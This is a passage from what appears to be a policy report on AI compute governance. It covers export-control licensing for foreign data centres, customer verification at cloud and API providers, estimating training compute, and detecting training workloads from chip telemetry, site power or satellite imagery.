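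TPP also measures capacity rather than use. The figure for 760 H100s is the same whether a customer rents them for a weekend or a year, and whether they are busy or idle. An operator can therefore calculate TPP from its list of machines and contracts, without measuring anything.

Deciding which machines to count takes more judgement. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company at one site and another 500 at a second site. Each group has a TPP of about 7.9 million, under the threshold. If the two sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the rule applies. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves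 Chinese and other covered customers from the rest.

It also matters whether several customers count together. BIS refers to "companies" headquartered in the listed countries in the rule's summary, but to "an entity" in its fuller description. Ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would be over the threshold if the operator has to add them up, but well under it if each counts separately. Only the operator has the customer list needed to calculate the total.

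### Who has the duty and who has the facts

A server maker that ships accelerators to a data centre abroad needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. Under American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that the use is highly probable, and an official or a court can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. BIS also expects chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership by people or companies in the listed countries.

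But an exporter that asks all the right questions still depends on the operator's answers, because it sells to the operator and not to the operator's tenants. It can ask for a list of tenants, which the operator may refuse to give for confidentiality reasons, or for a signed assurance that none is Chinese-owned, which the exporter can do little to verify. There may also be no tenants to list at the time of sale, because operators often order machines long before they have filled the building.

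The operator learns the facts later, when tenants sign contracts, and BIS has tried to allow for this. If a data centre abroad starts providing significant computing power to a covered company after the chips arrive, the owner, operator or anyone else who makes the transfer must obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster add that this applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original export.

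Operators that were already serving such customers when the rule came out must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after its effective date, if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". An operator in Malaysia may be out of reach of an American court, but it will want to buy the next generation of chips. The deadline also gives every operator with American accelerators a reason to identify the ultimate parents of its current customers. That may improve the records more than any check on new customers.

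The operator in the example, however, has the same difficulty as the exporter. Its customer is the Singapore reseller, but whether it needs a licence depends on where the group that owns the reseller's tenant is headquartered. If the operator asks the reseller and receives a plausible false answer, it could argue that it had no knowledge. The reseller does know, but it may own no chips and have no plans to buy any, so the threat of future export restrictions would worry it much less.

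The rule now also requires a licence for advanced accelerators going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenants will be, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. For other buyers in these five countries, American officials can ask about a data centre's intended customers before the chips leave. In countries with no such general requirement, the exporter has to decide for itself whether what it knows means it needs a licence.

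BIS has also exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. An operator whose tenant is a Chinese retailer has to know what the machines are doing to tell whether the exemption applies, because the retailer's identity is not enough.

Data centres inside the United States appear to fall outside the remote-access requirement. An American operator that buys its accelerators at home and rents them to a foreign company over the internet has not made an export, re-export or transfer in a foreign country. The 2024 proposal would have covered that foreign company.

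American officials have relied on customer checks inside China too. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. One condition is that the recipient checks its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The recipient would be in China, where American officials would find it especially hard to verify the results of those checks.

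### Accounts at model API providers

Cloud operators can investigate their very large customers because there are few of them, but model API providers have enormous numbers of small customers. An ordinary API account requires little more than an email address, a means of payment and sometimes a phone number, so the provider learns about as much as a shop learns from an online order. Customers can falsify these details in the same ways as they can with a cloud operator, but for much less money.

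Providers have asked customers for more proof of identity when a model or its use seemed riskier. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a verification process for organisations that wanted its most advanced models through the API. Someone at the organisation had to present a government-issued identity document from a supported country, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026 OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme that let security professionals verify their identity to use its models for sensitive work with less interference from safeguards.

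An identity document shows that a particular person was willing to vouch for the account, but not who owns the organisation. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not offer its services, such as China. The Jakarta company would therefore be ineligible for an account, even though it is based in Indonesia. But an email address or card number doesn't reveal a parent company. The provider can investigate ownership properly only when a customer is large enough to negotiate a contract, so for small accounts it has to rely mainly on the customer to obey the terms.

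The ownership tests also differ. Someone in Shanghai who owned 30% of a start-up would count as its beneficial owner under the 2024 cloud proposal, but that stake alone would not make the start-up ineligible for Anthropic's services. The November rule depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A provider that also rents out accelerators could have to ask the same customer several different ownership questions.

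### Resold access

Some businesses open accounts with a provider and resell access to them. A buyer in a country the provider does not serve pays the reseller and queries the model through the reseller's computer. The provider sees only the reseller's accounts, which may be in false names, and a connection from a permitted country.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. It said the developers got access through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The details given at sign-up evidently did not stop the accounts from being opened, and Anthropic linked the accounts partly by how they behaved.

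Document checks would make a network of that size much more expensive. With a limit of one organisation per document every 90 days, a reseller that wanted 20,000 verified organisations at once would need about 20,000 documents and people willing to lend or sell them. It would do better to get a few verified accounts and send a lot of traffic through each. The provider would then have a real name for every account but would not know who was sending the requests.

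Honest businesses hide their users from the provider in much the same way. When a law firm's document software sends a contract to a model, the account belongs to the software company, and the provider may never learn the law firm's name. If the software company reaches the model through a cloud marketplace such as Amazon's Bedrock, the account is with Amazon, which puts the law firm one step further from the model's developer.

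OpenAI partly addresses this problem by letting software companies attach a code to each query that stands for the person who sent it. It recommends that they generate the code by scrambling a username or email address, so that OpenAI doesn't receive the original. OpenAI can then tell that one user out of thousands is causing trouble and ask the software company to deal with that person. A regulator would have to go to the software company to learn the user's name. A dishonest reseller could attach the same code to every query, or make up a new one each time.

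## How much computing was done, and of what kind

A cloud operator can work out from a customer's invoice the most computing the customer could have done. To find out how much the customer actually did, and whether it was training a model or running one, the operator needs readings from the machines. In 2026 researchers published several tests of how much such readings reveal, run on small machines and simulated data centres.

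### What a cloud operator records

Heim and colleagues describe four layers of technical data that an operator could hold. A node is a single machine in a data centre, often with eight accelerators, and a cluster is a group of nodes linked to share work.

| Layer | Examples | Do operators collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes |
| Cluster | Power consumption, data traffic between nodes | Yes |
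| Node | How busy each accelerator is, how hard its memory is working | Some do |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No |

Operators need the billing layer to charge their customers and the cluster layer to spot faults. They also meter the data that enters and leaves the data centre, and sometimes charge for it. They can collect the node layer with existing tools. Confidentiality terms normally prevent them from accessing the workload layer.

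The evidence for the table comes from privacy policies, public documents and conversations with operators. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial operators, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. They learned that operators often already collect both cluster and node readings, and use them to understand what customers are running and to improve the service. Six companies is a small sample, and the interviews are almost three years old. But Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have all published research based on similar readings from their data centres, which suggests the practice is common among the largest operators.

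The extra load from monitoring is unlikely to stop the others from doing it. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) recorded the power, activity and communications of GPUs across a large academic cluster every second, and matched the readings to the job each GPU was running. The extra load on the machines was negligible.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how ready they are. It rates billing and similar records as ready to use, and software that infers the type of workload as ready only where customers cooperate.

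### Counting the compute

Compute accounting means estimating how much compute a customer or workload has used. The basic formula is the one behind Heim and Egan's figure of 48,000 H100s:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

The operator's bills give the number of chips and the time, and the manufacturer's data sheet gives the peak speed. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the chips reach. An operator with no readings from the chips has to assume a value for utilisation.

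Heim and colleagues give an example. They estimate that a developer who wanted to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days would need around 60,000 H100s, assuming a utilisation of 34%. They don't state the peak speed they used. If the H100 is working with 16-bit numbers, its peak is about 989 trillion operations a second, and the answer is much lower:

90 days ≈ 7.78 million seconds

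989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 7.78 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 0.34 ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per chip

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup>) ≈ 38,000 chips

The developer would need 60,000 chips only if its hardware had a peak of about 630 trillion operations a second, or if it ran H100s at a utilisation of about 22%. If an operator had to report customers capable of such a run and flagged only those with at least 60,000 chips, it would miss a customer with 40,000 that could finish in under 90 days.

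The number format matters even more. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, and most frontier training runs use that format, as far as Epoch AI knows. At that speed, with the same utilisation, about 19,000 chips would be enough. An operator that sees only the bill doesn't know which format the customer is using, so its estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, in addition to any error from utilisation.

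Node readings reduce this uncertainty. The academic cluster's monitoring system, for example, separately recorded the activity of the parts of each chip that handle different number formats. The simpler, standard "GPU utilisation" figure can mislead, because it is the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all. A chip that spends much of its time moving data can be busy 100% of the time and reach only 40% of its peak speed. An operator that put the 100% into the formula would then overestimate the compute by a factor of 2.5.

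Power consumption is another possible guide, since a working chip draws far more power than an idle one. But power doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations, so the operator would have to measure the relationship for each type of chip.

A meter built into the chip could count the operations directly. Ansari reports that the H100 already contains counters for this, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and someone who controls the machine's software can access them. A meter that an outsider could trust would need further research. Ansari cites one estimate that leading chip companies would take between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them.

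### Why the total is an upper bound

A compute total, like the chip-hours on an invoice, is an upper bound on the computing used by any single workload, because the customer may have run several. It covers only work done with this operator, and the customer may also rent from others.

However, a figure based on assumed utilisation is not a strict upper bound, because chips that the operator assumed were running at 34% of their peak might have reached 45%. To get a figure that the customer could not have exceeded, a regulator would have to assume 100% utilisation. For 38,000 H100s over 90 days, that gives about 2.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations with 16-bit numbers, or 5.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> with 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit figure is the safest bound, but it is almost six times the best estimate, so a rule based on it would catch many customers who were far below the threshold.

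Even perfect measurements of every chip would give only an upper bound on the compute that went into a finished model. Chips repeat work after a crash, for instance, and the operator can't tell which operations contributed to the final weights.

The operator can lower the bound by looking at how the machines are connected. If the 38,000 chips are in four clusters with no fast link between them, and the meters show little traffic from one to another, no single training run is likely to have used more than about a quarter of the total.

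The speed of a cluster is also useful because it shows what a customer could do in future. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second with networking faster than 100 gigabits a second. That is roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. An operator could report this before anyone had used the machines.

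### What developers and API providers can count

A developer can calculate the compute from the design of its model, without looking at the chips at all. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Running the model on one token takes about two operations for each weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The total for a training run is therefore:

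compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights count in this calculation. The cloud operator can't do the calculation because it doesn't know the number of weights or tokens.

WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the European Union requires developers to keep records of how they estimated their training compute, and lets them base the estimate on either the hardware or the model's architecture. A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office. The two methods use different records, so a regulator could compare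 the developer's figure with the cloud operator's. If the developer reported more compute than the chips could have delivered, or far less than they probably did, the developer or the cloud operator would have to explain the discrepancy.

An API provider can also work out how much computing it does, because it usually charges by the token and so counts them. Answering queries takes two operations per weight for each token, compared with six for training, so a provider that processes a trillion tokens a day with a model of 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day. API providers therefore have knowledge of the compute used for the inference they sell, contrary to the common summary, but not of the compute used to train the model, unless they also developed it.

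### Why training and inference leave different traces

Workload classification means inferring what kind of task is running without reading its code or data. It can work because training and inference make different physical demands on the chips.

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the chip runs the model on some text to get predictions. In the backward pass, it calculates how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Then it updates the weights. Inference uses only forward passes, so for the same amount of text, training takes about three times as much computation and correspondingly more energy.

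The chip's power consumption also falls briefly during the update, because the chip spends most of that time reading and writing memory.

In a large cluster, thousands of chips calculate, stop to exchange results, and calculate again almost in unison. *EasyRider* (2026) describes an H100's power falling by 80% almost instantly when it stops to communicate. Using similar figures for the chip, *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates that 100,000 H100s training together could make a site's power consumption swing by about 67 megawatts. It also notes that measured swings repeat at intervals of one second to tens of seconds.

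A cluster that answers queries has no such common rhythm. Each query begins with a short burst of heavy calculation while the model processes the prompt. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, which uses less power. Thousands of users send queries at different times and get answers of different lengths, so the bursts tend to average out.

Data centre managers already plan around the difference in power use between training and inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres, which found that training left only about 3% of power capacity to spare because the chips all reach peak power at the same time. Inference left about 21%, enough for an operator to install extra servers on the same supply.

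An average power reading can hide differences between workloads. *Minos* (2026), a paper on a system for classifying GPU workloads, compared a language model answering queries with a scientific program on the same type of AMD chip. The language model's power consumption spiked throughout its run, whereas the scientific program left the chip almost idle most of the time, with occasional very large bursts. A single figure, such as the average or the peak, would not have described either program adequately, so a classifier needs a series of readings over time.

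Power readings are also easier to interpret if each machine does one thing at a time. Operators often run training jobs on whatever chips their query service doesn't need at the moment. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data centre run this way and finds that mixing the two smooths its total power demand. At such a site, a reading for the whole building would reveal little about either workload, though readings from individual chips might still separate them.

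### Experiments on real chips

For several years the main evidence for workload classification came from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released readings from 3,430 jobs that ran on Nvidia's V100, an accelerator from 2017. Each sample covered about a minute and contained seven readings, such as power consumption, temperature and memory use. The task was to identify which of 26 types of neural network had produced each sample.

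Their best classifier was right 93% of the time, using readings from the middle of each job. It did worse with readings from the first minute, possibly because most jobs begin by loading data in much the same way. In another 2022 paper, Matthew Weiss, who had also worked on the challenge, and others reached 95% with the same data.

The 95% figure measures how accurately the classifiers distinguished one kind of network from another. All 3,430 jobs were training jobs, so the classifiers were not tested on telling training from inference. The result shows that the readings contain a lot of information, but it is not evidence that cloud operators can detect training, though people sometimes cite it as such. Ansari, for instance, describes it as the accuracy of classifiers in identifying AI training workloads.

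Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested this directly in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, on machines with up to eight data-centre GPUs. Of these jobs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering or cryptocurrency mining. The largest AI models they trained had 70 billion weights.

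The researchers recorded nine standard readings from each GPU every second, including its power consumption, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They then trained a random forest, a program that builds hundreds of decision trees and combines their votes, to detect whether a 30-second stretch of readings came from a training job. They tested it on jobs left out of the data used to build it.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training workloads and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other workloads as training. Its accuracy was almost the same with five seconds of readings as with 30. When the researchers left one GPU model out of the data used to train the classifier, it still correctly classified more than 99% of ordinary workloads on that GPU, so operators might not have to retrain it each time they buy new chips.

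Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service collects several of the same readings from enrolled customers' machines. If it collects them often enough, Nvidia could in principle use a similar classifier to find out which of those chips are training models. The common claim that a seller knows nothing about what chips do after the sale would then be wrong for enrolled chips.

Whoever controls a machine's underlying software could falsify these readings, as with the unsigned readings that Fleet Intelligence takes from Hopper chips. This matters less to a cloud operator checking on its customers, but a regulator checking on the operator would be relying on the company it was investigating.

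For that situation, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried a sensor that the regulator could own. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings. For each of 17 language models, they recorded inference ten times and each of three kinds of fine-tuning ten times. The other 250 recordings were of 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip.

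Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The weight update was the clearest sign of training. Accuracy hardly fell when they kept only one sample in 256, so a cheaper instrument might be enough. But someone would have to install a probe on every GPU that the regulator wanted to watch, and guard it against interference by the operator.

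### An experiment on simulated data centres

Putting one meter on the cable that supplies a whole building would be far easier. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for training in such a meter's readings by searching for a regular beat in the power consumption, repeating about every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Real training runs speed up and slow down as chips overheat or network links get congested, so the program follows the beat as it drifts.

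They compared two versions of the same data centre, one where a large training run used most of the power and one where inference did. Both also ran several small training and fine-tuning jobs. When set to raise a false alarm 1% of the time, the program detected at least 96% of the large training runs from five minutes of meter readings, with as few as two readings a second.

All of these power readings came from a simulation. The training part uses a model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which draws on published measurements. Ko and Zhu noted that measurements from the newest data centres were not publicly available. Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real readings. If power use during real inference is more periodic than they assumed, the false alarm rate will exceed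 1%. They plan to repeat the work with real machines and an external meter.

The program would also react to anything else with a similar beat. For example, a company that runs a model on millions of documents overnight may process them in large, regular batches. Kimpson and colleagues found that a single A100's power management caused a slow oscillation in its power consumption. Conversely, some training runs have steps that last ten seconds or more, so their main beat would be too slow for the range the program searches.

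In all three of the 2026 studies, accuracy fell when someone had deliberately disguised the workload.

### How many alarms would be false

A classifier that is right 98% of the time can still be wrong in most of the cases it flags. Imagine an operator with 1,000 clusters, of which 20 are training models. It applies Rahman and Tajdari's classifier once to each:

20 × 98.9% ≈ 20 true alarms

980 × 3.06% ≈ 30 false alarms

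Only about 20 of the 50 alarms, or 40%, would be correct. In the original experiment, 97.4% of the classifier's alarms were correct, but more than half of what it examined was training. The same classifier does worse in the example because it has many more chances to raise a false alarm.

The operator could clear an innocent cluster with an hour's readings if the errors were random, because the cluster would be unlikely to trigger the alarm repeatedly. But a workload that resembles training for 30 seconds may well resemble it all day. Kimpson and colleagues combined five-minute readings over 24 hours, using a method meant to limit false alarms to one in 1,000, and got three in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. A real site with an unusual workload might trigger a false alarm every day.

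Billing records offer a simpler solution. A regulator interested in very large training runs can ignore clusters that are too small for one. Suppose only 40 of the 1,000 clusters are big enough, and they include all 20 that are training. The classifier would still raise about 20 true alarms, but now only 20 innocent clusters could trigger false ones:

20 × 3.06% ≈ 0.6 false alarms

Almost every alarm is now correct, even though the classifier is no better. This is a good reason to check the invoice first and use the more elaborate readings only for the largest customers.

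Heim and colleagues also suggest asking those customers what they intend to run. A customer with a sufficiently large cluster would declare its plans, and the operator would check the declaration with a classifier. If the classifier's result didn't match the declaration, or its confidence was low, someone would follow up. A false alarm might mean a phone call for the customer. Reporting the customer to a regulator is much more serious, and Heim and colleagues think even a 5% error rate might be too high for that.

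### Reinforcement learning

Some training consists largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives the model problems, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks. The model writes many attempts at each one, a program or another model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is ordinary inference, and only the adjustment involves the backward pass and weight update that classifiers are designed to detect.

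In 2024, Heim and colleagues placed reinforcement learning in a stage after the main training, in which developers refine the model with a smaller amount of data. Developers now rely on it much more, especially to improve reasoning, so an operator can no longer treat it as a small addition to the main training.

Developers often use separate groups of chips for generating a model's attempts at tasks and for adjusting its weights. If a project used 10<sup>26</sup> operations, four-fifths of them to generate attempts, a classifier that looked at each chip separately would label most of the chips as doing inference. These labels would be correct, but an operator that counted only the operations on chips labelled "training" would report 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a fifth of the total.

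Whether to count computing that a cloud operator labels "inference" depends on the rule. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* says that the European count covers computing that contributes directly to changes in the weights, including the generation of synthetic data. Attempts that a model writes for its own training would seem to qualify, despite the operator's label.

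The operator might do better by looking at the whole cluster. Data flows all day between the internet and the chips that serve the public. Chips that generate attempts for reinforcement learning send them to a second group of chips, which adjusts the model's weights and sends back new ones. An operator that records traffic between nodes could notice this exchange without reading the data, and conclude that the two groups belong to one project.

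There is little direct evidence on how well this would work for reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari's breakdown of their jobs includes none, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested only fine-tuning and inference. Kimpson and colleagues studied only training in which the chips work in sync, and it is unclear how regular a pattern of activity a reinforcement learning project would produce.

### From eight chips to tens of thousands

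The experiments on real hardware were far smaller than frontier training runs. Rahman and Tajdari's jobs used about 117 GPU-hours in total. A run on 38,000 H100s for 90 days would use about 82 million GPU-hours, about 700,000 times as many. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, if trends continued, the largest training run two years later could use the equivalent of around 2.5 million H100s.

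A bigger cluster should in some ways be easier to classify, because chips that work together have to exchange data, which adds to the evidence. Rahman and Tajdari found training on several GPUs easier to detect than training on one. Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm of training changed the power consumption of a single A100 by only a few watts out of 370, because it had no other chips to wait for.

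A classifier trained on experimental workloads may be less accurate on real clusters. Heim and colleagues noted that researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few types of machine, with standard software and data. Customers write their own software, and a large cluster nearly always has some broken machines and some jobs restarting.

Cloud operators are best placed to find out, since they have the machines and the readings, and can ask some customers what they were running. An operator that is also a developer, such as Google, could use its own training runs as labelled examples. Operators' results would be more informative than those of any experiment so far.

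### What outsiders can work out

A government or research group can estimate a data centre's computing capacity without access to the site. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and the cooling equipment is usually outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling equipment from the pictures, counts the units and measures their fans. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, it has worked out how much heat a unit of a given size can remove. It then makes two calculations:

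power for computers = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = power for computers ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other equipment)

The overheads cover things like lighting, networking and the other parts of a server. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it makes an assumption based on the owner's recent purchases.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two fans each. Epoch AI's model put their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI thinks its figure for a site's computer power is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Errors can be larger if it misidentifies the equipment. It once mistook condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which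 was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Satellite images can also show whether a building is in use. At Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI looked for turning fans, which leave coloured smears in the images, and for water vapour above the cooling towers. It concluded that one building was operating in May 2026 partly because cars were parked in front. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site had about 170 megawatts of computer power by August, enough for chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

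Those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second with 8-bit numbers. At 34% utilisation, they could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about three weeks. An outsider can therefore make the same kind of estimate as a cloud operator that has only its billing records, though with a wider margin of error. Outsiders can also compare sites. For example, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

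On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database included 46% of the world's AI compute, but the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. The database is more likely to miss sites below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of compute. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of accelerators with no obvious cooling equipment outside. The work is also hard to repeat from the published method alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

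Outsiders know much less about who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has the capacity of 199,000 H100s, but calls its identification of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". When one company rents from another, the arrangement is often secret.

Photographs show little about the kind of work either, since the fans run during both training and inference. A power company may be able to learn more. Ko and Zhu mention reports from grid monitors that link AI data centres to oscillations in the power supply about once a second, the sort of pattern that training produces. The company supplying a data centre could look for that pattern at its own meter, without asking the operator.

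Training may become harder to detect from a site's power consumption. Large power swings can damage equipment and destabilise the grid, so operators have good reasons to smooth them out. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing completely removed the training pulses from the power consumption of one very large cluster. The power company serving such a site would see a steady load whether or not anyone was training a model.

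## What the work contains: code, data and model weights

An operator that has correctly identified a training run still doesn't know what data the model is being trained on. The data is stored on the operator's disks and processed by its chips, but its staff usually can't read it or aren't allowed to. Some of these barriers are promises and others are technical, so a government that wanted operators to inspect the data would find some barriers much easier to remove than others.

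### Two training runs that look the same

Suppose two customers each rent 512 H100s for 14 days. One trains a model on web pages and books. The other trains a model on biological sequences, the long strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins. Both reach 40% of the chips' peak speed:

512 chips × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second × 0.4 × 1.21 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

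Under Executive Order 14110, only the second customer would have had to report its run, because of the lower threshold for biological data.

The chips do almost the same work in both cases. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, whether the token is an English word or one letter of a gene, and the chips then perform the same multiplications. If the two developers choose the same model design, their invoices and power readings will match, and a workload classifier will correctly label both runs as training.

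The amount of stored data might differ between a model trained on English text and one trained on DNA. If each model has 7 billion weights, each run processes about 6 trillion tokens. A token of English text is about four characters long, so the text would fill about 24 terabytes. A model that reads DNA one letter at a time would need about 6 terabytes. But a text dataset could also take up 6 terabytes if the developer trained on it four times, so the operator couldn't conclude much from the size.

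| Record | Would it differ between the runs? | Who holds it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice, power and chip readings | No | Operator |
| Amount of stored data | Perhaps | Operator |
| Addresses the data came from | Yes, if the customer downloaded it directly from a gene database | Operator and database owner |
| Names of machines and storage folders | Yes, if the customer chose descriptive ones | Operator |
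| Emails to the operator's sales and support staff | Perhaps | Operator |
| Dataset, code and finished weights | Yes | Developer, with copies on the operator's machines |
| Test results | Yes | Developer |

The names customers give their machines are a good clue to what the work contains. A customer who calls a cluster "genome-model" has told the cloud operator what it is for. Under the service terms of AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business), labels that customers attach to their machines do not count as customer content, so AWS's promises to protect that content don't cover them. However, AWS advises customers not to put sensitive information in labels, and a customer who wanted to hide the work would choose a name that didn't reveal it.

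### What the contracts forbid

In its customer agreement, updated in June 2026, AWS promises not to access customer content "except as necessary to maintain or provide the Services", or to comply with the law or "a binding order of a governmental body". It also promises to tell the customer about any such order, unless the law forbids it.

Suspected abuse is another exception. AWS can require customers to provide information about their content "to verify your compliance with the Agreement". If AWS reasonably believes that content is illegal or breaks its rules, it can ask the customer to remove that content, and can usually block access if the customer has not done so within two business days. But AWS needs a reason for suspicion, and training a model on DNA is unlikely to provide one alone, since it is neither illegal nor unusual.

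*Compute Monitoring*, a 2025 note by Lisa Lu, compares these terms with Microsoft's and Google's. Microsoft denies its staff access to customer data by default and hands data to governments only through a valid legal process. Google's terms are looser and allow it to process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

These terms can prevent an operator from checking even a serious accusation directly. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to CTech, the reported total was about 8,000 terabytes. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, so it hired a law firm to investigate. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says nobody involved opened the customer's files.

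The investigators worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and emails. These supported parts of the newspaper's account, showing that the Israeli defence ministry was using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. In September, Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff, Microsoft's president, Smith, acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

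Microsoft acted without reading the files, but only after outsiders had told it what they were. Its storage records alone would have looked the same for an archive of films or weather data. Because such records don't identify the work, it is also hard to stop a customer from moving it to another subscription. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft would not say how it would prevent the Israeli military from shifting its operations to any of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

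### Access controls and encryption

Besides forbidding staff by contract to look at customer data, a cloud operator can use access controls meant to make it difficult. AWS says that nobody can log in to the host computer or read a customer's memory on its Nitro System, the hardware and software underneath its rented machines. It also says that engineers doing maintenance have a limited set of commands, all of them logged, and that none gives access to customer data. Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge* reprints an AWS announcement that the company has written this restriction into its service terms and that a report by the security firm NCC Group supports the design.

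AWS staff therefore can't simply decide to look, and a court order wouldn't give them a way in. But AWS designs and updates the Nitro System, so it could presumably build a version that let them in, and customers rely on AWS not to.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Whether a cloud operator can read a customer's encrypted data therefore depends on who holds the key. Google encrypts all stored customer content by default, and AWS has done the same for new files in its main storage service since January 2023. If the operator manages the keys, encryption protects against someone who steals a disk, but the operator could still decrypt the data. Customers of AWS and Microsoft can also keep the keys themselves, which makes it practically impossible for the operator to read the stored files.

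Encrypting stored files doesn't protect the data during training, because a chip can't train a model on encrypted data at any practical speed. The machine has to decrypt the text or DNA data first, which leaves it readable in memory, along with the weights and code. The customer is then relying on access controls again, unless it uses confidential computing.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine. The hardware decrypts code and data only inside this area and blocks the operator's software from reading them. Nvidia's H100 and data-centre processors from Intel and AMD have TEEs.

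A TEE makes it much harder for the operator to see the work than ordinary access controls do, because the operator would have to defeat hardware that another company designed. But Ansari lists several successful attacks on SGX, an earlier Intel design, and notes that a TEE can leak information through its power consumption and timing. The operator has the machine in its own building, so it is better placed than most attackers to try such attacks.

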